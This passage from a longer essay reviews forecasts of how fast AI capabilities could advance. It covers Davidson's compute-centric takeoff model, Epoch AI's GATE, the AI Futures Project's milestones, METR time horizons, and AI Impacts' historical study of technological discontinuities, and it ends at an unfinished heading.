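Davidson starts with the effective compute needed for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. His median is 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms. He took the range of possible values from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as "Bio Anchors", which based its estimates on the human brain.

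Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do 20% of those tasks, the point where his takeoff starts, would need 10,000 times less training compute. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence is weak and conflicting. In people, a 10% bigger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. By what Davidson admits is a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times bigger would add about 120 points, which suggests a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude. Progress in language models suggests a wider gap. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size, which would multiply compute by 300 × 300 = 90,000, or about five orders of magnitude.

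He interpolates between 20% and 100%. If the share of tasks AI can do rises evenly with each order of magnitude, it is 20% at 10³² operations, 40% at 10³³, 60% at 10³⁴, 80% at 10³⁵, and 100% at 10³⁶.

At each time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run by multiplying the efficiency of algorithms, the computation a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. Effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do, which affects how fast all three factors grow. AI that does part of the research speeds up progress in software and hardware. AI in the wider economy raises output, which leaves more money for training. Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" when AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. After that, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap.

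In this model, people move to the tasks AI can't do, which loosens the bottlenecks. If AI automates half of all tasks, twice as many people can work on each remaining task, so output at least doubles. If there is also unlimited AI labour for the automated half, output rises eightfold. More generally, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. The upper limit comes from Davidson's guess about how well one task can substitute for another. For *x* = 20%, the range is 1.25 to about 2. These figures leave out machines and buildings, which the full simulation includes as a further bottleneck.

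The last step is to read off the time between 20% and 100%. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, that time is about 12 years if AI contributes nothing and about 5 years if it helps.

### Distance divided by speed

A simpler calculation gives similar answers. Takeoff lasts as long as the gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it. In the slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson builds up the speed from three parts, in orders of magnitude per year:

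| | More spending | Cheaper computation | Better algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous decade | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| While crossing the gap | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Spending grows more slowly during takeoff because companies run into limits on budgets and chips, but help from AI doubles the pace of the other two. The slides then give three very tentative cases:

| Case | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Speed per year | Length of takeoff |
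|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | About 3 years |
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | Half a year |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

The longest takeoff is 32 times the shortest, and neither case involves a discontinuity.

Davidson also ran the full simulation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and 80% of takeoffs lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is shorter than the 5 years his best guesses gave, partly because he excluded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already do more of the economy's work than it evidently could in 2023. Excluding them reduced the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

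The median rises to 4.3 years if takeoff is measured from 20% to 100% of the tasks in hardware and software research, instead of tasks in the whole economy. AI research may be easier to automate than most work, so AI might already be doing a lot of it by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy.

### Sooner but slower

Forecast dates for human-level AI are earlier when the forecast includes the work of sub-human systems. Davidson's simulation gives a median date of 2043 for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors, although both use the same estimates of the compute required. He attributes about six years of the difference to help from sub-human systems, and smaller amounts to other changes.

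The size of the gap has a less obvious effect. Suppose AGI needs eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers have today. They advance by one order of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, and by 2.5 a year after that because AI helps:

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Years until AI can do 20% | Years from 20% to 100% | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
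| 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

In every row, AGI would take eight years without help from AI. With a wider gap, useful systems arrive earlier and help for longer, so AGI comes sooner but takeoff lasts longer. Someone who expects AGI soon *because* limited systems will help to build it should therefore expect more warning than someone who expects those systems to be useless until just before AGI.

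This holds only if the compute required for AGI is held fixed. If AGI needs much less compute, it comes sooner and takeoff is usually faster, because the compute gap crossed during takeoff can't be larger than the gap remaining between today's AI and AGI. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ operations, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

In the full simulation, AI's help grows as it takes over more research, so the approach to AGI gets steeper. Davidson's report gives the median time each quantity takes to double, in years:

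| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Computation per dollar | Efficiency of algorithms | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In Davidson's model, the world economy is growing at an ordinary 3% or so a year ten years out, but by one year out it is growing fast enough to nearly triple in a year. Davidson warns that the model's output growth rates are too high because it assumes companies use new AI as soon as it exists.

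### Letting the model choose the investment

Davidson's investment figures are assumptions, and he calls them hacky. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, derives investment from the returns it brings. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and other capital to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Investment produces effective compute, which automates tasks and so raises output, and the planner reinvests part of this output.

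GATE keeps Davidson's idea of a gap. Below a threshold, AI does a fixed starting share of tasks. Above it, the share is

starting share + (1 − starting share) × (orders of magnitude above the threshold) / (gap)

If the starting share is 10%, the gap is four orders of magnitude, and effective compute is 100 times the threshold, AI can do 10% + 90% × 2/4 = 55% of tasks. In GATE, developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more computation each time they run the system, so AI can do some tasks earlier than the size of its training run alone would allow, but at a higher cost.

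GATE users can choose whether displaced workers move to other tasks. Suppose AI provides unlimited labour for a third of tasks. With one plausible setting for how well tasks substitute for each other, output rises to 2.25 times its old level if no workers can move, and to about 3.4 times if they all move freely. The real outcome would presumably fall in between, but GATE models only the two extremes.

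The planner is a bigger simplification. It acts for the whole world, while real companies compete and may rush a system out or hold it back for reasons unrelated to total consumption. GATE also omits AI's effect on research outside AI, which Epoch says could make its growth estimates too low.

### Milestones on the way to AGI

With its median inputs, GATE reaches AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely given up "AGI" as a forecasting target. Its own model has three stages:

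1. It runs up to an *automated coder*, AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, so this is Cotra's parity applied to one part of AI research.
2. The next milestone is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which also matches the best human researcher's taste in choosing and interpreting experiments. It can do all of AI research without people.
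3. Automated research then leads to *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and to superintelligence.

Human-level AI in the usual sense arrives only in the third stage, after AI has taken over its own development. The first two milestones require only the skills used in AI research.

The original version estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI's contribution to research.

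After that, coding matters less, because a company with unlimited programmers still has a limited supply of chips for experiments. It can go faster by choosing better experiments, so the speed of the later stages depends heavily on research taste. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips. With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before if only taste improves. But doublings did get faster in 38% of his simulations. Lifland's overall judgement in December 2025 was a 30% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years.

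### The latest dates

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median for the automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Time horizons had grown faster than they expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

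In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier again. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the actual dates later.

The August update also introduced a much simpler way to date the automated coder. "Uplift" is the number of times faster programmers work thanks to AI, so uplift minus 1 is AI's contribution. The method assumes that this contribution grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the contribution at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date in spring 2028. Other inputs would change the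 wait:

| Inputs | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Automated coder at an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 |

The uplift of 4 comes from the Anthropic survey mentioned earlier, and 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect. These are very different estimates of how much AI helps programmers today, but the forecasts they produce are less than three years apart.

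The AI Futures Project found that extrapolating uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, and took this as somewhat encouraging. The agreement provides little independent confirmation, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

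### One input, twenty years

The time-horizon version is far more sensitive to its inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, points out that changing one of the version's 33 inputs can move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This input determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder.

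Small differences in the trend matter because they compound. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows about a thousandfold in 40 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, all the doublings together take 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, at which point the horizon is infinite. The two trends are hard to tell apart with only a few years of data. The AI Futures Project prefers the accelerating trend because it expects AI to eventually beat people at tasks of any length. In December 2025, switching to the steady trend delayed the automated coder in Kokotajlo's forecast by five years, to 2034.

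Kwa's alternative model has eight inputs and doesn't use time horizons. AI's share of AI research follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it, so people always do some of the work. The median date for 99% automation is still 2032, and by 2035 most simulations show research output at 300 to 3,000 times its old level. Kwa calls this clearly transformative. If he is right, a transformation can happen while people still do some of the research, provided their share becomes small enough.

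Kwa's simplified model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so he doesn't claim to predict how quickly superintelligence would follow. He wrote the model up in about 15 hours and puts little weight on the exact date.

### If the last tasks are much harder

Kwa's curve gives a way to measure how much the last few tasks matter. In his model, cutting the share of work left to people tenfold takes roughly 1.5 to 4.2 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes 3 to 8.4 orders of magnitude, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 1.5 to 4.2.

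Davidson's model and GATE instead reach a point at which every task is automated. The AI Futures Model does too, because its curve for automated coding would level off at 105% if that were possible, so it reaches 100% at a definite level of ability. The AI Futures Project defends this by saying that AI will eventually be able to do every important coding task. That seems likely in the long run, but the result also depends on the last task being automated soon after the others, and 105% is little more than a convenient number.

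A last task that is hard to automate undermines forecasts of AI research less than forecasts of AGI, because under Amdahl's law, automating 99% of research work can already make research up to a hundred times faster, if chips don't limit it.

### If ability isn't one scale

All these models assume that more effective compute lets AI do more tasks in a roughly fixed order. In GATE, economic incentives can change when AI takes over each task, but not the order. The AI Futures Model separates coding from research taste, but ties both to effective compute.

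In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that using brain size as evidence means treating intelligence as one-dimensional, while AI has large advantages at tasks where training data is plentiful, memory helps, or answers are easy to check. He suggests that technology may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, with methods that were nowhere near able to automate the rest. AI could similarly automate 20% of today's tasks without being close to automating the others.

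Unevenness of this kind can mean a wide gap, which makes takeoff longer. It can also mean that more effective compute alone will never let AI do some tasks. Suppose 80% of tasks depend on effective compute and 20% depend on experience that AI can gain only by doing physical work. When effective compute reaches 10³⁶, AI can do the 80%. By Davidson's definition, takeoff hasn't finished, and bigger training runs won't finish it. But if the 80% includes every task in AI research, AI could already be improving itself without people.

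Milestones such as the automated coder handle this case better because they depend only on the skills that matter for the next stage, but they don't remove the problem. The AI Futures Project admits that its translation from research ability to general ability is very rough, so its dates for top-expert-dominating AI deserve less confidence than its dates for automated coding. Even coding may involve more than one kind of ability. Halstead thinks AI's judgement and alignment (whether it reliably does what its developers intend) might delay the automated coder. If so, better technical skill alone wouldn't let a company do without its programmers.

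### If deployment lags behind ability

Davidson's model assumes no delay between developing AI and using it, but he expects one. He guesses that it will take about 3 years to go from AI that *could* do 20% of tasks to AI that could do all of them, and about 10 years to go from AI actually doing 20% of tasks to AI doing over 95%, if AI does what people want.

Delays most weaken the feedback loop in which revenue from AI pays for more training, because AI companies earn less if hospitals and law firms are slow to adopt it. Like Cotra, Davidson expects shorter delays within AI companies. A company might even keep its best systems for research because it gains more from faster progress than from sales. Capability takeoff could then go ahead with little sign of it in the economy. He put the chance at about 15% that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to world output before it became able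 to disempower humanity.

If much stronger systems find ways around the regulation or caution that held back weaker ones, the delays could also end abruptly and make impact takeoff sudden.

### What has happened since

The structure of Davidson's model has held up better than its inputs. He conservatively assumed that human effort alone had been doubling algorithmic efficiency every 2.5 years. METR's simpler model uses a growth rate of fivefold a year for January 2026, which means efficiency doubles about every five months. Computing power has also grown faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, his model gives median dates for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with newer data.

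Davidson's assumption that AI would speed up AI research well before it could do everything has held up. METR's investigation of Anthropic, described earlier, supports it. The AI Futures Project used to model the current pace of progress as if it came from people alone, but dropped this simplification in August because it had become increasingly false. AI coding also fits Davidson's expectation that AI would automate AI research ahead of the wider economy. The AI Futures Project noted in April that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

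The AI Futures Project's forecasting record is mixed. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought benchmark progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, but by April he had to revise his forecasts toward faster progress. On the other hand, events by August had moved at only about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, depending on the measure.

The single scale is the assumption that fits current AI development least well. Developers now improve AI through practice on long tasks and extra computation at the time of use, as well as through larger initial training runs. The AI Futures Project says that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default. The index avoids having to add up different kinds of training, but as a single number it can't show that AI has become excellent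 at coding while remaining poor at something else.

Davidson's central prediction, the time it takes for the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate to rise from 20% to 100%, remains untested. Forecasters can't reliably measure that share, so they can't say whether his takeoff has begun. Kwa doubts that data from before 2026 can usefully test his model, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

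## The historical record of sudden jumps

The simulations in the previous section all assume that AI improves smoothly, so they can't show how likely a sudden jump is. Other technologies offer some evidence. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) searched the history of technology for jumps and measured them.

### How to size a jump

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how AI Impacts chose their cases. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs that rose abruptly. They then looked for measures with usable data, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the size of ships and deaths from syphilis.

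AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a definite departure from it.

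There were 88 jumps of at least ten years, spread over 20 of the 38 trends, and 39 of them were large. Only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14:

| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 |
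| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 500 |
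| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

A large jump needn't have large effects. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, recounts that the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently never filled its cargo holds, and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but its payload was small and it was mainly meant to frighten people. A technology can also evidently transform society without a jump on any of the obvious measures, by changing the rate of progress. Penicillin caused no jump in the American figures for syphilis. The printing press didn't clearly cause one in book production, but the time it took for production to double fell from 104 years to 43.

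Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This makes sense because an engineer can push one feature very far by sacrificing others. A score on a single AI benchmark is more like one of these features than like a measure of overall value, such as profit.

Some of the large jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 mph in 1903. The fastest ocean liner averaged roughly that speed six years later, so if the aeroplane could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes couldn't fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as ships, so 16 years of improvement in aeroplane speed showed up in the transatlantic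 record all at once. The missile of 1957 is similar. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, so the first one to do it was bound to beat every aeroplane. Grace points out that people could have predicted this jump from the trend in rockets, though not from the transatlantic record alone.

### How far to trust the count

About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to have jumps, so it treats this figure as a loose upper limit on how common they are. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years. At that rate, someone watching fifty independent measures would expect to see one about every 20 years.

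A sample that wasn't chosen for its jumps gives a fairly similar answer, though it relies even more on one person's judgement. One forecaster took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged, mostly from their articles, that 12 had gone through a big discontinuity. He guessed that a third of those, or 8% of the sample, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

The results also depend on which curve a researcher extends. AI Impacts normally assumed that progress was linear or exponential. The size of British warships, which it used as a stand-in for ships in general, grew more like a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. If that is the right curve, the *Great Eastern* was about 11 to 13 years ahead of its time rather than 400.

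A more basic objection is that progress may look smooth on a graph but seem sudden to anyone who isn't a specialist. European shipbuilding might have progressed quite steadily, but the people who saw European ships arrive for the first time had not seen the earlier ones. A government that learns about an AI system only when somebody uses it could be in the same position.

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI: the ratings of chess programs and the error rate in image recognition. Neither had a jump equal to ten years of progress. But *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) describes a discontinuity in image recognition in 2012, when deep learning arrived. The two findings are compatible, because a jump can be obvious on a graph and still equal only a few years of progress, though that is a lot in a field that moves as fast as AI.

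### How wide "human level" is

If people's abilities all fell within a narrow band, AI could go from worse than almost everyone to better than anyone very quickly, even without a jump. Yudkowsky has argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny compared with the whole range of possible minds. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* tests this against tasks where AI has already gone through the human range. A series of companion pages gives the dates:

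| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Better than anyone, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Better than anyone, 1994 | 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Better than anyone, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | 21 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert, 1996 | Expert, 2016 | 20 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

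Many of the dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses the year in which a program's rating passed the highest human rating, rather than 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, because one match doesn't show which player is better overall. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, infers the 2017 date from how badly a later version of AlphaGo beat the version that had defeated the world's top player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mostly on Wikipedia, which gives conflicting accounts. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the starting date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives a figure of about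 ten years, but the dates on the page are twenty years apart. The untrained people in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) were five volunteers, mostly friends of the researchers.

Errors of a few years would hardly matter for the board games, where AI took decades to go from weak to strong human play. But we shouldn't expect every ability to improve as slowly as chess play did. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later attempt to extend the list, was hampered because people often test programs only against experts, which leaves no record of when AI passed a beginner.

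How sudden a jump looks also depends on what is timed. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* counts from the first program with minimal ability to the first superhuman one, as AI Impacts does. AlphaZero, by contrast, went from knowing only the rules of chess to playing better than any person after hours of practice against itself. The paper concedes that this second kind of leap may be more relevant to transformative systems. Anyone watching only that training run would have had almost no warning, although the world had decades of warning about chess programs in general.

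For general models, the human range on technical tests looks much narrower. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places AI models, tests and groups of people on one statistical scale, treating each group as if it were a model. On this scale, the best AI models passed the average person in December 2022, skilled people from outside the field in February 2024, and PhD-level experts in May 2025. The lab projected they would pass top performers around October 2027.

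Most of the human groups have only two to four scores, and one of the scores for skilled non-experts comes from a single PhD student. The lab also left out eight of the 38 tests, and all eight were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. When it put them back, the average person ranked above the experts, largely because crowd workers had taken the common-sense tests on which AI used to do badly, while skilled people had mostly taken hard science tests. A scale that can rank an average person above a specialist can't be used to set a single date for human-level AI.

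### Does a slightly worse system come first?

Christiano argues that takeoff will be gradual because somebody will build a slightly worse system before the decisive one, and the slightly worse system will already have large effects. Chess strongly supports the first claim, since people spent half a century making chess programs gradually better.

AI Impacts adds an economic reason to expect smooth progress in whatever people value most. Suppose a gun firing at just over 500 metres per second were worth a hundred times as much as one firing just under, and today's best guns reached 100 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach the threshold. The speed of guns might then jump, but value for money would not, because the better gun would be so expensive. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since their power jumped but their cost-effectiveness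 did not clearly do so.

The second part of Christiano's argument has weaker support, because worse versions of both the car and the aeroplane came first and did very little. Early cars existed for years without displacing horses because they weren't good enough, and then better cars displaced horses quickly. Aeroplanes had no effect on the transatlantic record for 16 years after the first flight.

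Yudkowsky expects AI progress to jump in this way. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives his view that the gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees, which share 95% of our DNA, "lightly suggests a critical threshold". On this view, a machine becomes far more powerful once its last necessary part is in place. He treats this as separate from recursive self-improvement, which he considers a bigger reason to expect a sudden jump.

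AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for mathematics or spaceflight. It is much less clear that early humans were far ahead of their relatives at surviving and reproducing. Engineers aiming directly at human achievements might have found useful intermediate steps. Much of our success may also come from language, which lets people pass on what they learn, so the threshold could apply to groups rather than individual brains. The chimpanzee comparison would then be more relevant to combined systems than to one brilliant machine.

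Both sides can find examples, but the historical record favours Christiano's view that technical progress rarely jumps. It doesn't show that the precursors of transformative AI will be useful enough to give much warning.

### Missing gears and remaining breakthroughs

Martin and Eth (2021), in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, broke the dispute into smaller questions as part of a model of AI risk. Their summary of the main positions shows where the disagreement lies:

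| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI's self-improvement become explosive? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Will there be a jump around human level without it? | Yes | No | No |
| How will the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | It will double every few weeks or months |
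| Will many systems have comparable power? | No | Yes | Yes |

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree about explosive self-improvement. They disagree about whether something sudden happens without it.

Martin and Eth ask whether computing power or software will be the last thing missing. If it is computing power, a jump can happen only if AI with almost enough of it is much less capable than AI with enough. If it is software, they ask whether the last piece is a "missing gear" that makes all the other pieces work. Their likely example is a complete simulation of a human brain, since a simulation that is 99% finished presumably has far less than 99% of the brain's abilities.

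If there is no missing gear, they count the breakthroughs that remain, assuming for simplicity that all are about the same size. The last of two would then cover half the remaining distance, and the last of fifty would cover 2%. "Few" means at most two new paradigms on the scale of deep learning and nine smaller advances. An intermediate number means roughly as many as AI has had so far, or somewhat more.

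They admit they have no settled definition of a breakthrough. The "few" category is also awkward because it includes zero. If present methods need only more computing power, no final insight remains to cause a jump, and the answer depends on the computing-power test instead.

Their tests are about AI that matches people in general, but they also help in assessing other routes to transformation. A specialised system needs only the breakthroughs for its own field. Fewer of these probably remain than for all fields together, so each could be a bigger step, and the last could come while AI is still poor at everything else. The field's output would jump less if people could do the part that the AI can't. For example, an AI system that can do everything in research except choose experiments can work for a scientist who chooses them, so the last breakthrough adds less than it would if the system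 had been useless until then.

The telegraph is a better analogy for a combined system. One ship lost the end of its cable at sea after laying over a thousand miles, and that cable carried no messages. On the next attempt, messages crossed the ocean within about a day of the cable reaching port. A network of AI agents could be like that unfinished cable if every agent works but nothing coordinates them, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest in their discussion of better orchestrators. Counting breakthroughs in the models would then miss the important one, which would be in coordination. But agents are easier to rearrange than a cable, and a partly connected group can often do part of the work, so most combined systems probably have useful precursors.

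### A steady index and sudden scores

AI now has a much longer record of its own than the two trends AI Impacts studied. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so researchers can't use a single one to track progress for long. Ho and colleagues link benchmarks through models tested on several of them, and estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Their method doesn't assume that capability rises smoothly over time.

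The index has nevertheless risen quite smoothly. Epoch AI puts the best score at 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Between the last two, the score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI gives as the trend since 2024. The clearest departure from a steady rise was an acceleration in 2024. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

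Individual tests look completely different over the same period. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to favour human experts. Two other tests rose even more abruptly:

| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
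| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the first score in the table is from the original 50 problems and the second is from a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in the easier tiers. Faulty problems could have lowered earlier scores, so the true rise may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests, though still very large.

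ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles and handles the model's responses. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Changing the software around the model added 37 points, more than the roughly 33 points gained by moving from the previous leading model, Claude Opus 5, to Astra.

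Even the rise on the standard harness may not be a discontinuity. Opus 5 scored about 30% on 24 July, and Astra's score came on 3 September. The best score's odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure, went from 0.005 in March to 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September. They rose about 86-fold in roughly four months and then about fourfold in six weeks, so they roughly tripled each month in both periods. Three scores can't establish a trend, but these show how steady growth in the odds can produce a jump in percentages. Scores on a test designed to be just out of reach will stay near zero for a while, then rise steeply, then level off near 100%, much as success at the ten-skill job did earlier.

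An average can hide such rises. In a plain average of 38 tests, one test that went from 5% to 98% would add only about 2.4 points. If scores on different tests rise sharply at different times, the average climbs steadily. Epoch's index is more sophisticated than a plain average, but it also reduces many abilities to one number. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a philosophical version of this objection, arguing that if minds can't be ranked from less to more intelligent, whatever grows exponentially on such a graph isn't intelligence.

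Anyone forecasting a discontinuity therefore has to specify both the measure and the unit. A ten-year standard works for bridges but is far too coarse for AI. At 15 points a year, a ten-year jump in Epoch's index would be 150 points, while the whole rise from GPT-4 to Astra was 41. If a company had released Astra the day after GPT-4, the jump would have been worth only about five years of progress even at the slower pace of that time, and AI Impacts would not have counted it as a discontinuity.

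### Where the time-horizon record stops

METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring useful work. As IEEE Spectrum explains, METR records how long people take to do a range of tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. At a 50% success rate, METR puts the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, three and a half hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

There is no sign of a jump in the trend, but its pace is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the full record since 2019. Globaia, which republishes METR's data, gives 129 days. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 129 days.

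The absolute length of a time horizon depends on whose time is measured. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates the time a typical AI researcher would need without AI, and notes that METR used professional contractors with about five years of experience. Such choices can shift every horizon up or down, but they probably affect the doubling time much less.

A larger problem is that the current tasks can no longer reliably measure the most capable AI models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and by April 2026 the horizon had reached roughly 17 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 129 days, it would have passed 40 hours by October. METR couldn't reliably use the existing tasks to distinguish that growth from a halt in April or a sudden jump to month-long projects.

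This is unfortunate, because the next stretch of the trend would settle a disagreement. *METR Time Horizons* considers whether the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was temporary. If it came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results, it might last little more than another year. The smooth part of METR's record is good evidence that no jump occurred below 16 hours, but it provides no evidence about longer time horizons.

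### What the industrial revolution can show

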